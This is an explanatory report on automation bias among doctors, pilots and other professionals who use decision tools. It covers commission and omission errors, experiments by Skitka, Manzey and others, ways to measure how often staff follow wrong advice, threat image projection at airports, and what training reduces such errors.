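# Accountability and awareness policies for professionals who use automated decision tools

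## How automated advice misleads professionals, and what policy can change

Doctors, pilots, lawyers and public officials increasingly use computer output to make decisions, such as a suggested diagnosis, a cockpit warning, a risk score or a confirmed dose. A decision tool gives a professional a recommendation, warning or classification and leaves the decision to that person. Such tools are usually right, but professionals sometimes follow them when they are wrong, or miss a problem they would have caught alone because the tool gave no warning. Accountability and awareness policies are rules that try to prevent these errors by governing what professionals know about their tools' failures and whom they answer to for decisions made with a tool's help.

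In a well-known 2013 case, a San Francisco hospital gave a boy 39 antibiotic pills at once when the correct dose was one, as UCSF (2015), the university that runs the hospital, acknowledges. The nurse, Brooke Levitt, had worked there for ten months. According to The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor’s office* (2016), the dose seemed high to her and she thought of checking with the head nurse, who was busy. Levitt scanned the barcode on the first pill, and the system confirmed that the intended dose was 39. Hours after swallowing the pills, the boy had a grand mal seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

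The barcode scan could only confirm that the dose matched the order, and the order was wrong. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015) describes the earlier steps. A physician had reconfirmed the order and a pharmacist had processed it. Both of them, like the nurse, passed over alerts because the numbers looked right and nobody noticed that the variable behind the dose calculation was wrong. The staff ignored warnings that might have stopped the dose, and the nurse then trusted a confirmation that should not have reassured her. A policy of telling everyone to distrust the computer would have helped with the barcode scan, but staff would have been just as likely to ignore the alerts, or more likely.

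### The terms

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a tool's output instead of checking for oneself, and so to repeat the tool's errors. *Automation Bias*, a study of airline pilots in simulated flights by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, provides the standard wording, describing automated cues used as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias produces two kinds of mistake. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation despite having better evidence available, as Levitt did. An omission error is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it, as when a pilot on autopilot lets the aircraft drift off its altitude because no alert sounds, although the altimeter reading does not match the flight plan.

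In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) count an error as automation bias only if the person had contrary evidence within reach. A pilot who follows a bad navigation instruction when nothing in the cockpit contradicts it has made an error, but has not shown automation bias. They also exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload. A rule that punishes every wrong decision made with an automated tool will therefore punish many people who had no real chance to know better.

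Policy aims for calibrated reliance, which means accepting a tool's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Awareness means knowing how a particular tool fails and how people tend to err when they use it. Levitt, for example, would have needed to know that a barcode scan checks whether a pill matches the order but not whether the order is correct. Accountability means having to explain a decision to someone who can reward or sanction it. People can be held accountable for how they reached the decision (process accountability) or for how it turned out (outcome accountability). Accountability does not automatically improve performance. When Mosier and colleagues imposed it on their pilots, performance did not change significantly. Liability is narrower than accountability and means a legal duty to compensate for harm or, in criminal law, exposure to punishment for it.

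### What an imperfect aid costs and what it gains

A hospital accident cannot show whether computerised ordering does more harm than good, because nobody writes up the overdoses that the same system prevented. Answering that question requires comparing performance on the same task with and without the aid. Skitka made this comparison with 80 undergraduates and described it in *Automation*, a final report to NASA on experiments from the 1990s.

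Each student flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. The main task was to keep a marker on a moving target with a joystick, which took steady attention. Students also had to press the right button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. The eight flights included 100 such events in total. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended the response. The aid gave no prompt on six events and a wrong directive on another six, so it was 94% reliable on each count. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and the map never did.

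| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not flag | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong directives followed, of 6 | 3.92 | none given |
| Correct responses on the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses on all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students without an aid almost never missed the six unflagged events, while students with one missed about two in five of them, even though both groups had the same screen and gauges. Commission errors were even more common. Only one aided student followed none of the wrong directives, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

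Yet the aided group did better overall. Going by the group means, people with the aid gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about six fewer on the twelve where it failed. If people kept behaving the same way, the aid would stop improving overall performance once it failed on roughly one event in five. That estimate is crude, because people presumably adjust to a tool that fails so often. Banning the aid would have prevented the errors it introduced but left more errors in total.

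Counting both kinds of failure, the aid was right on 88 of the 100 events, so a student who always followed it would have scored 88. The students who used it scored 88.67. They caught some of the aid's failures, but their lapses on events where it was right cancelled nearly all of that gain. Laws often require a person to stay in the decision on the assumption that the person will catch the machine's mistakes, but in this experiment human judgment improved the score by only about two thirds of an event in 100.

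The students' errors also did not come from overrating the aid. Asked afterwards, they put its reliability at about 81%, well below the true 94%. They already believed the system could make mistakes, so a general warning to that effect would have added nothing. Students who felt more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and waypoints tended to make more errors of both kinds. This correlation comes from a questionnaire they filled in after the session, so it may partly reflect how they explained their own performance to themselves. It is still one reason to consider accountability.

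Professionals are not obviously less likely to follow bad automated advice than the students, who were monitoring gauges for course credit with no lives at stake. In a 1992 flight simulation that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of the pilots complied, although other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, a quarter made the same mistake.

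### Not looking, or looking and deferring

Those pilots may never have looked at the other indicators, or they may have looked, seen the conflict, and given the automated advice more weight than it deserved. Skitka calls the failure to look "short-circuited analysis" and the undervaluing of other evidence "discounting". Her report describes three studies that try to separate the two.

Skitka tested whether people commit these errors because they fail to check other evidence or because they discount it. The experiment put the contrary evidence directly in front of them, which should eliminate the bias in the first case but not in the second. Seventy students imagined that they were flying a twin-engine aircraft when they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended turning it off, but the gauges showed engine 1 as normal and engine 2 as failing.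 Each student chose which engine to shut down 18 times, while Skitka varied the distance to the nearest airport and the stated reliability of the computer and of the gauges. Reliability ranged from 50% to a maximum that the report gives as 90% in some places and 99% in others. A choice for the computer counted +1 and a choice for the gauges −1, so a group that favored neither would average zero.

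The average was 0.01. Students chose the more reliable source, and split about evenly when the two were equally reliable. Another 69 students considered a car whose computer and gauges disagreed about its oil pressure, and 61 more considered a nuclear reactor that might be overheating. The averages for these two groups were −0.01 and 0.04. Skitka concluded that people who commit these errors mostly fail to look for other evidence, and do not discount it once they have it.

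Individual scores varied widely around the averages. In the aircraft study they formed two clusters, one favouring the computer and one favouring the gauges, and in the reactor study they were spread almost evenly from one extreme to the other. A mean of zero can come from a group without bias or from one in which half the members favour the computer and half favour the gauges. Hospital staff who favour the computer will follow its mistakes whatever their group's average. The students also had no history with these imaginary computers, so they had not learned to trust them through months of correct advice.

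In the car and reactor studies, students also leaned towards whichever source indicated a need for action over the one implying that nothing was wrong. In the reactor study, the average was 0.36 in the computer's favour when the computer recommended a shutdown, and 0.38 in the gauges' favour when the gauges indicated one. Students leaned most strongly towards action when doing nothing might release radioactivity. Since most alerts recommend doing something, part of what looks like deference to a machine may be an ordinary preference for acting when the stakes are high.

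Later work suggested that discounting is part of the explanation. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Skitka and her co-workers reported in a 2000 journal article that people who believed computers to be better decision-makers made more commission errors, though the link was fairly weak. The link had been strong in earlier experiments, where all the relevant data were easy to reach. Skitka's group took this to mean that attention and effort matter most when the evidence takes work to find, and that beliefs about the machine matter more when it does not. This interpretation is hard to reconcile with the scenario averages, but it fits the two humps rather well.

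Jovchevski and colleagues use these findings to distinguish two kinds of automation bias. Weak automation bias is following the tool without consulting readily accessible contrary evidence, while strong automation bias is following it despite being aware of such evidence. Their example from war seems to be the strong kind. In Iraq in 2003, crews of the US Army's Patriot missile system acted on its threat classifications although they had noticed that some of the displays were incorrect, and they shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Levitt's case has elements of both kinds, because she did not ask the head nurse and she dropped her own doubt after the scan.

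A rule-maker needs to know whether professionals fail to look at the evidence or look at it and discount it, because the remedies differ. If they fail to look, useful rules would give them access and time by requiring the screen to show the underlying evidence beside the recommendation, the professional to record a first opinion before seeing the tool's, and the employer to staff the ward so that a busy head nurse is not the only safeguard. Skitka was encouraged that her results pointed to a failure to look, since she thought real discounting would be very hard to correct. Her training experiment only partly supports that hope, because telling students about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors but did not change omission errors.

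Such rules do much less to prevent deference. A doctor may truthfully sign a statement that she reviewed the scan and still have accepted the software's reading over her own. Jovchevski and colleagues propose design features that add friction, so that the user has to reflect on the tool's recommendation before acting on it. They liken failing to look to negligence, a familiar idea in law, but someone who looked and then deferred has done the check that most rules demand. That person failed to exercise judgment, and it is far from clear how an inspector or a court would prove that.

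### Whether the bias persists with current AI

*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that more than 100 experts helped to guide, finds that automation bias persists with new AI tools and varies with the task, the interface and the accountability of the user. The clearest estimate in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The mammogram that contradicted the suggestion was on the screen the whole time. Some readers may have looked at it less carefully than they would have alone, but a failure to look seems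 unlikely to explain such a large drop.

It is less clear whether generative models, which give advice in fluent prose, make the bias worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers this plausible but reports no study that tested it directly. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians using a generative model showed the bias in their diagnoses when the model was wrong. This is evidence that the bias also occurs with generative models, but it does not show whether they cause more of it than older tools.

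Professionals vary in how much they defer to automated advice. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study with mostly nurses, found that participants reported lower trust in the wrong recommendations but still accepted half of them. It contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice. Other research documents algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen a tool err reject its advice even where it outperforms them. A policy that only discourages reliance can lead professionals to reject good advice.

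### Who can act

Much of what strengthens or weakens the bias lies outside the individual's control. Parasuraman and Manzey, whose 2010 account Jovchevski and colleagues draw on, found that it grows when a tool recommends a specific action instead of supporting the user's analysis, and when users get no case-by-case indication of how confident the tool is. Workload, time pressure and the way an organisation distributes accountability matter as well. Developers decide what the screen shows. Deployers, meaning the organisations that put a tool into use, such as hospitals, airlines and public agencies, decide on staffing and procedure. Six kinds of institution can change what both of them do, or what professionals themselves must know and answer for:

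- Legislators can impose duties on developers and deployers by statute, and can settle how liability falls between them and the professional.
- Safety regulators, such as medical-device agencies and aviation authorities, decide which tools may enter use, after what testing, and which failures someone must report.
- Licensing boards set what a professional must know, and be able to do unaided, to gain and keep a licence.
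- Courts decide after a harm who pays, and whether the professional met the standard of care, which is the conduct they expect of a reasonably competent member of the profession.
- Insurers set premiums and conditions of cover, and can charge more where a deployer does not check how its staff use a tool.
- Public purchasers can refuse to buy a tool unless the contract secures error data, access for auditors and training for users.

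## Measuring how often professionals follow wrong advice

The easiest figure for a hospital or public agency to collect is how often its staff agree with their decision tool, because it only has to compare the tool's output with the final decision. On its own, this agreement rate is close to useless, because it counts agreement with wrong advice the same as agreement with correct advice.

Suppose two teams each make 1,000 decisions with a tool that is wrong in 60 of them. Both teams agree with the tool 948 times and overrule it 52 times. The first team overrules 48 of the 60 wrong outputs and only 4 of the 940 right ones, so it gets 984 decisions right. The second team follows all 60 wrong outputs and overrules 52 of the right ones, so it gets 888 right. An inspector who had only the agreement rate could not tell the teams apart.

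*Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study from Singapore, compared radiologists' readings with an AI's. Consultants and junior residents agreed with the AI at similar rates (84.1% and 81.4% of readings), but when they disagreed with it, the consultants were right about 45% of the time and the junior residents only 33%.

### The four outcomes

A useful count sorts every decision by whether the advice was right and whether the professional followed it. The absence of a warning counts as advice that nothing is wrong, so an omission error goes in the same row as any other wrong advice that someone followed. Three rates describe all the outcomes: *p* is the share of advice that is wrong, *a* is the rate at which professionals follow wrong advice, and *r* is the rate at which they reject right advice. The last column of the table uses illustrative values of *p* = 6%,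 *a* = 60% and *r* = 3%.

| Advice | Professional | Result | Share of all decisions | Per 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Follows it | Correct | (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) | 912 |
| Right | Rejects it | Error | (1 − *p*)*r* | 28 |
| Wrong | Follows it | Error | *pa* | 36 |
| Wrong | Rejects it | Correct | *p*(1 − *a*) | 24 |

In a two-way decision, such as whether to call a patient back for more tests, anyone who rejects wrong advice ends up with the right answer. Accuracy is then the sum of the first and last rows:

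accuracy = (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) + *p*(1 − *a*)

In the example, this comes to 93.6%. With more than two options, the true figure would be lower, because someone can reject wrong advice and still pick another wrong answer.

Whether 93.6% accuracy is good depends on how the same people do without the tool. If they are right 90% of the time unaided, the tool helps them even though they follow most of its mistakes, but if they are right 96% of the time, they would do better without it. The tool alone is right 94% of the time here. The professionals catch 24 of its mistakes but reject 28 of its correct answers, so they do slightly worse than if they had always followed it. The students in Skitka's study did about as well as their aid would have done alone.

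The unaided baseline also matters for *a*, because a radiologist who gives the same wrong answer as the software may have followed it or might have made that mistake without it. If radiologists working alone would have got 20% of those cases wrong, the tool accounts for only about 40 of the 60 percentage points.

### How much extra suspicion is worth having

Suppose the hospital now puts a warning on every screen to make staff more suspicious of the tool. The warning lowers *a* from 60% to 40%, but staff also become more suspicious of good advice, and *r* rises from 3% to 6%. Accuracy drops from 93.6% to 92.0%, because the warning prevents 12 errors per 1,000 decisions and causes 28.

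The trouble is that right advice is so much more common than wrong advice, so a small change in how people treat it outweighs a large change in how they treat the rest. The warning breaks even when

rise in *r* = *p* / (1 − *p*) × fall in *a*

When the tool is wrong in 6% of cases (*p*), a rise of only 1.3 points in how often staff reject correct advice (*r*) cancels out a 20-point fall in how often they follow wrong advice (*a*). If the tool improves until *p* is 1%, a rise of 0.2 points is enough. A warning that did some good when the software was poor can therefore start to do harm after an upgrade, even if staff respond to it exactly as before. A trial that reports only how often trained physicians resisted wrong advice can't show whether the training was worthwhile, because it leaves out how often they rejected correct advice.

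### When one error is worse than the other

Accuracy gives every error the same weight, but few people in medicine or aviation would agree that all errors are equally bad. A simple correction is to assume that following wrong advice does *k* times as much harm as rejecting right advice, which makes the largest acceptable rise in *r* *k* times larger. The hospital's warning, which prevented 12 errors and caused 28, is then worth having if *k* is above about 2.4. With *p* at 1%, *k* would have to be about 15.

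This correction is still too crude for most real decisions, because the harm comes from misses and false alarms, and people can cause either one by following the tool or by rejecting it. A doctor can miss a cancer by following a wrong "clear" result or by rejecting a correct "suspicious" one. Evaluators should therefore calculate *a* and *r* separately for each kind of output.

Suppose a screening tool marks 9,500 mammograms as clear, but 12 of those women have cancer. Readers follow the tool in 60% of the 12 cases. A new rule makes them look harder at clear results, which cuts that to 40% and finds 2.4 more cancers on average. Readers also reject 4% of correct clear results instead of 3%, so they recall about 95 more healthy women. Overall accuracy falls, but a screening service might well accept about 40 unnecessary recalls for each extra cancer found. If the rule instead made readers doubt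 the tool's "suspicious" results, they would spare some healthy women a recall but miss cancers that the tool had found.

### What the reader studies measured

Most estimates of *a* in medicine come from reader studies, in which doctors assess a fixed set of cases and the researchers already know the answers. One is the experiment reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI suggested a category for each mammogram. Its suggestions were all correct for the first 10, which were a training set, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

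| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column is the famous result, but the left-hand column shows that all three groups did not follow correct suggestions nearly one time in five, so *r* was far higher than in the example above. When the columns are weighted by the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions, the inexperienced readers got about 62% of the 40 mammograms right and the very experienced about 71%, compared with 70% for someone who copied every suggestion.

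BI-RADS has several categories, so a reader could reject a wrong suggestion and still choose a wrong category. *a* was therefore at most 80% for the inexperienced radiologists. Every mammogram also came with a suggestion, so there was no measure of how well the radiologists read unaided. Correct suggestions may have raised the results in the left-hand column above what the radiologists could achieve alone, in which case the drop between the columns overstates the harm from wrong suggestions.

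The direction of the error also mattered. When the suggested category was too high, Dratsch and colleagues scored bias at an average of 4.0 for inexperienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced readers. Errors in that direction tend to lead to unnecessary tests rather than missed cancers, which is another reason to count errors in each direction separately.

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found a much sharper difference by experience. They gave 20 radiology residents 15 written descriptions of breast images, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Every case had two versions, one with a sensible estimate and one with a misleading estimate, so the misleading estimates could not have been paired with harder cases. Each resident saw only one version of each case. Among the ten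 early-stage residents, correct decisions about what to do next fell from 77.3% with sensible estimates to 45.3% with misleading ones. Among the ten advanced residents, they fell from 90.7% to 89.3%, a difference well within chance.

Senior staff may not be safe, since the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment lost 37 points. The residents were reading text that already described the findings, and the misleading estimates were off by at least 33 percentage points, so an experienced reader could probably see the contradiction at once. Someone reading a real mammogram has to find the evidence before they can notice that the advice contradicts it.

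Neither study shows whether doctors would have done better without a tool. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison. Each of 21 clinicians judged four real cases, two with software that highlighted behaviours and suggested a diagnosis, and two without it. They were right 57% of the time with the software and 67% without it. That is a difference of four correct decisions out of 84 decisions in total, which could easily be chance.

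The published percentages also allow a full count of the four outcomes. The software was apparently right in 32 of the 42 aided decisions, and clinicians rejected its advice in 12 of those. It was wrong in the other 10, and they followed it in 6. So two thirds of the errors came from rejecting good advice, and a campaign against over-reliance would have addressed the smaller problem. (The study's most quotable result, that trainees were right 0% of the time when the software was wrong, seems to rest on four decisions.)

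A very useful tool can also have a high *a*. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, the AI was wrong in 12% of cases, and readers followed it in 70% of its misses and 76% of its false alarms. These rates are approximate because some of the percentages in that analysis do not add up. Yet the readers' overall ability to tell abnormal scans from normal ones rose from 68.9% unaided to 90.0% with the AI, on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect.

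Professionals can also be less likely to follow wrong advice when it comes from an AI than when it comes from a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* studied radiologists who gave the second opinion on a mammogram after either a colleague or an AI had given the first. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if it came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI, at 80.8% against 85.0%, because the AI raised more false alarms, which left the second readers with more mistakes to correct.

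### Why laboratory figures do not carry over

The advice was wrong in 30% of test cases in the mammography experiment, half in the study of residents, and about a quarter in the autism study. Researchers need that many errors to measure an effect with a few dozen doctors, but a tool that failed so often would be hard to sell. Many reader studies also include a much larger share of diseased cases than doctors see in practice, which changes how often a tool errs and in which direction. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used one cancer for every healthy case, whereas real screening finds around 5 or 6 cancers per 1,000 women.

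The rate of errors from following wrong advice is *p*, the share of suggestions that are wrong, times *a*, the share of wrong suggestions that people follow. An experiment that inflates *p* inflates this error rate in proportion. If inexperienced readers follow 80% of wrong suggestions, they make 24 such errors per 100 cases when 30% of suggestions are wrong, and 1.6 per 100 when 2% are. The steep drop in the mammography experiment is therefore evidence about *a*, not an estimate of the drop to expect in a clinic.

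The value of *a* may not carry over from laboratories to clinics either. People who see one bad suggestion a month have less reason to stay alert than people who see them often. Psychologists have found something similar in visual search, where people miss a much larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect as stubborn and hard to reduce. None of the reader studies above tested whether it also applies to rare mistakes by a decision tool. If it does, *a* is higher in clinics, where *p* is lower, than in laboratories. However, doctors may be more careful with a real patient than with a set of old images.

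A trial in ordinary practice avoids the problem because it compares results directly, without estimating *p*, *a* or *r*. The best example in *Augmentation or erosion?* is the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the readers correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. These results are strong evidence that using this tool in this way helps. However, the trial does not identify which cancers readers missed because the AI had marked the image as clear, and few hospitals could run such a trial for each tool they buy.

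### Measuring reliance at work

A deployer can keep an override log. Whatever the law requires it to record, the log is most useful if it includes the tool's output, the final decision and, where practical, the professional's opinion before seeing the output. Recording that initial opinion distinguishes professionals who changed their minds from those who already agreed with the tool. Like the agreement rate, the override rate calculated from the log does not measure how often professionals follow wrong advice unless someone also determines whether the advice was correct.

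Reviewing overrides can show whether the tool or the staff made the mistakes. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested an AI on children with brittle bone disease and examined the 86 instances in which five or more radiologists disagreed with it. The radiologists were right in 76 of them, and most of the AI's errors were missed fractures. A hospital that found this pattern in its own log should be concerned about the tool rather than its staff. But agreement among five radiologists is a better check than one radiologist's judgment, so individual overrides would probably be right less often, as in the Singapore figures.

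The most important errors occur when a professional follows wrong advice, and the log records them as ordinary agreements, not overrides. To find them, someone has to judge a random sample of agreements again without seeing the tool's output, since a reviewer who sees it may make the same mistake. This is slow work. With the rates in the four-outcome table, about one agreement in 26 is a shared error. With *p* at 1%, it is about one in 160.

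A deployer can estimate *a* without waiting for the tool to fail by inserting known wrong outputs into the normal flow of work and counting how many the staff catch. With fifty of these seeded errors, an estimate of 60% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, which is precise enough to detect a serious problem but not a slight improvement. The system has to reveal each seeded error before anyone acts on it. Staff who reject every output would score perfectly on this test, so the deployer also needs to measure *r* for the same people.

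### Threat image projection

Airports have long used a similar method. Bombs and guns almost never turn up in passengers' bags, so screeners could work a whole career without learning whether they would spot one. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a real bag. The screener should flag the weapon, and the system then reveals that it was not really in the bag and records a hit or a miss. Many countries require threat image projection. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate must take remedial training and pass a test before they return to work.

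Screeners at the airport Riz à Porta and colleagues studied caught 88% of the projected threats, and earlier studies found rates between about 80% and 90%. These rates probably overestimate how many real weapons screeners would catch. The researchers asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the images, and the screeners judged about a third unrealistic. Sometimes the weapon passed through another object, and sometimes it lay where no terrorist would put it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with a bag. Obvious threats are easier to find, and screeners might learn to look for the signs of a pasted image. The scores are better for comparing screeners with one another, since people who do well on projected threats also do well on certification tests.

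Seeding may improve performance as well as measure it. Becker and colleagues had students search for a letter T among many Ls, with a T present in only 10% of trials. Adding 50 trials with a known T, followed by feedback, helped students find a larger share of the other Ts, and false alarms stayed very rare. By contrast, the hospital warning imagined earlier reduced one kind of error but increased the other. But when students had to search for both T and O and the extra trials contained only one of these letters, they got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking suggested that this was because students looked first at shapes that resembled the letter they had been seeing often.

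A hospital that seeds only missed fractures should therefore not expect its staff to get better at catching missed tumours. The seeded errors have to resemble the tool's real errors, and the mix has to change as the tool does. The experiments also imply that a seeded test makes people somewhat more vigilant, so the measured *a* is likely to be lower than it was before testing began.

An agency can collect scores without learning from them. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) used its threat-projection results. In every year from 2009 to 2014, some airports had failed to report their results, partly because of incompatible software, and the TSA had never analysed the national data. GAO considered the figures too incomplete to publish.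 The TSA then fixed the reporting and analysed several months of results. According to GAO, the TSA decided in 2017 that the system was good for keeping screeners vigilant but did not help in designing their training, because the images appear at random. It would instead rely partly on covert tests, in which people try to carry prohibited items through a checkpoint, although it had found in 2015 that the pass rates from one of its two covert programmes were probably too high.

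A more basic difference is that threat image projection tests whether a baggage screener can find a weapon when no tool has recommended letting the bag through. A hospital that copied the method exactly would learn how well its radiologists find tumours, but not how they respond to bad advice. To measure that, it would have to attach a wrong output to the seeded case, for example by having the software mark a scan with a known tumour as clear. If it showed the same scan to some radiologists with the wrong output, to others with the right output, and to others with no output, it could estimate *a*, *r* and the unaided baseline together.

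## Deciding what training must contain

A hospital that finds its staff following too much wrong advice will probably try training first, since it costs little and doesn't require changing the tool. Training can mean at least four things. A course in general AI literacy explains how AI systems work and how to question their output. An instruction to verify requires people to check a tool's advice before acting on it. A lesson about error explains automation bias and how omission and commission errors come about. In practice with a failing tool, people work with the tool while it makes mistakes and are then shown what they missed. If a rule requires only "training", staff will probably get a lecture or a memo, which can provide the first three but not practice, the kind with the best evidence behind it.

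### Telling people to check

The training experiment in Skitka's NASA report gave groups of students different instructions about checking an automated aid, comparing an instruction to verify with a lesson about error. Of the 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. They flew four simulated flights with the same tasks as in her comparison of aided and unaided performance, and the aid again missed six events and gave six wrong directives.

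| Training | What Skitka told the students | Wrong directives followed, of 6 | Share followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | They could check directives against the gauges and map | 3.84 | 64% |
| Must verify | They must check every directive | 3.31 | 55% |
| Lesson about error | People over-rely on such aids and make two kinds of error as a result; they must check every directive | 2.59 | 43% |

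Only the lesson about error made a statistically reliable difference. Students who received it were also told that they must check every directive, so the fair comparison is with the "must verify" group. Compared with that group, they made about 0.7 fewer errors out of a possible six, a good result for a few sentences of explanation. Even so, they followed 43% of the wrong directives, although the same screen showed a gauge or map they knew was accurate.

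None of the training reduced omission errors. Students missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events on average, and about half missed at least one, although the lesson had told them to keep watching when the aid was silent. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same split in the journal version of the experiment. A plausible reason is that a directive at least gives students a specific moment to check something. To catch an event that the aid had missed, they had to keep scanning the gauges for the whole flight while steering with a joystick, and they may not have kept up that effort even if they had resolved to before take-off.

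Skitka also added the word "Verify" to every directive for half of the students, and it had no effect. The word appeared beside right and wrong directives alike, so it didn't help students tell which ones needed checking. A standing notice that AI output may contain errors has the same weakness. An instruction to verify also doesn't make verifying easier. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

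More surprisingly, two-person crews did no better than individuals either. Students missed about 31% of the unannounced events. If two people each missed 31% and their lapses were independent, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time. The co-pilots were partly occupied, because Skitka gave them multiplication problems to stand in for navigation and radio work. But she also cites an earlier experiment in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone, presumably because each left some of the watching to the others. A parallel NASA study found that pilots flying in pairs showed the bias too. A hospital should therefore not assume that requiring a second signature on its form will catch more errors.

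### Practice with a tool that fails

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Skitka's results are consistent with this if "prevented" means eliminated. But Manzey's laboratory in Berlin had already found that one kind of training greatly reduces some of the errors.

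In the Berlin experiments, engineering students supervise the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. An automated aid raises an alarm when something breaks, offers a diagnosis and proposes a repair. The readings needed to check the diagnosis stay hidden until the student clicks on them and vanish after ten seconds, so the computer has a record of what each student looked at.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 students in this way and excluded one who did not follow the procedure. They warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid worked perfectly throughout training. For the other half, it failed to raise an alarm for two of the ten faults, and the experimenter told each student which faults they had detected. Everyone then worked for 100 minutes and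 met 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

When the tool first missed a fault, 80% of the students who had only heard the warning failed to notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had practised with missed faults. The groups were tiny (the percentages fit 8 people out of 10 and 2 out of 11), but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance. At the second missed fault, the figures were 22% and 18%. The warned students had by then experienced one miss, and they seem to have learned about as much from it as the others had from practice. In a hospital, that first miss would involve a patient, which is a strong argument for having staff experience it in a classroom instead.

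The practice had no effect on whether students accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end. About 74% did, with similar proportions in the two groups. An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, which Bahner and colleagues describe, found the reverse pattern. Students who had practised with wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only heard a warning, but they did no more checking while the aid was reporting no problems. People apparently learn to distrust the function that failed and keep trusting the rest of the tool, much as the students in the letter-search experiment improved only at finding the letter they had practised on. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training has to include failures of every function.

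This specificity is partly desirable. Someone who has seen a fracture detector miss hairline cracks should look harder for hairline cracks and continue to accept the detector's other findings. Training that made people distrust the whole tool would lower *a*, the rate at which they follow wrong advice, but it would also raise *r*, the rate at which they reject right advice.

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) provides the clearest evidence that experiencing a failure of the aid protects people against later wrong advice. In this study, 88 students did a longer version of the task. All had passed a test of finding faults without the aid and had been told to always cross-check it. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and it gave everyone one at the end. Nine of the 44 students without the earlier failure (20.4%) accepted the final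 wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had experienced it (4.5%).

The researchers also asked the students who worked for the full two hours how much they trusted the aid. Trust fell sharply after an early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but checking did not decline as it recovered. Students who had seen the early failure continued to open 97.4% of the relevant readings on average, compared with 92.0% among those who had not, and the extra checking took no measurable extra time. A hospital that surveyed its staff's trust in a tool would have concluded that the lesson no longer affected them, even though they were still checking as much.

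Two hours is still a short time, and neither experiment can show whether the effect lasts for months. The simulator also gave quick feedback, which medicine often lacks. A wrong repair left the alarm on, so a student learned of the mistake within minutes, whereas a radiologist who accepts a wrong "clear" result may not find out for years. Training can supply this feedback, but only if the instructor tells people which outputs were wrong and where the contrary evidence was.

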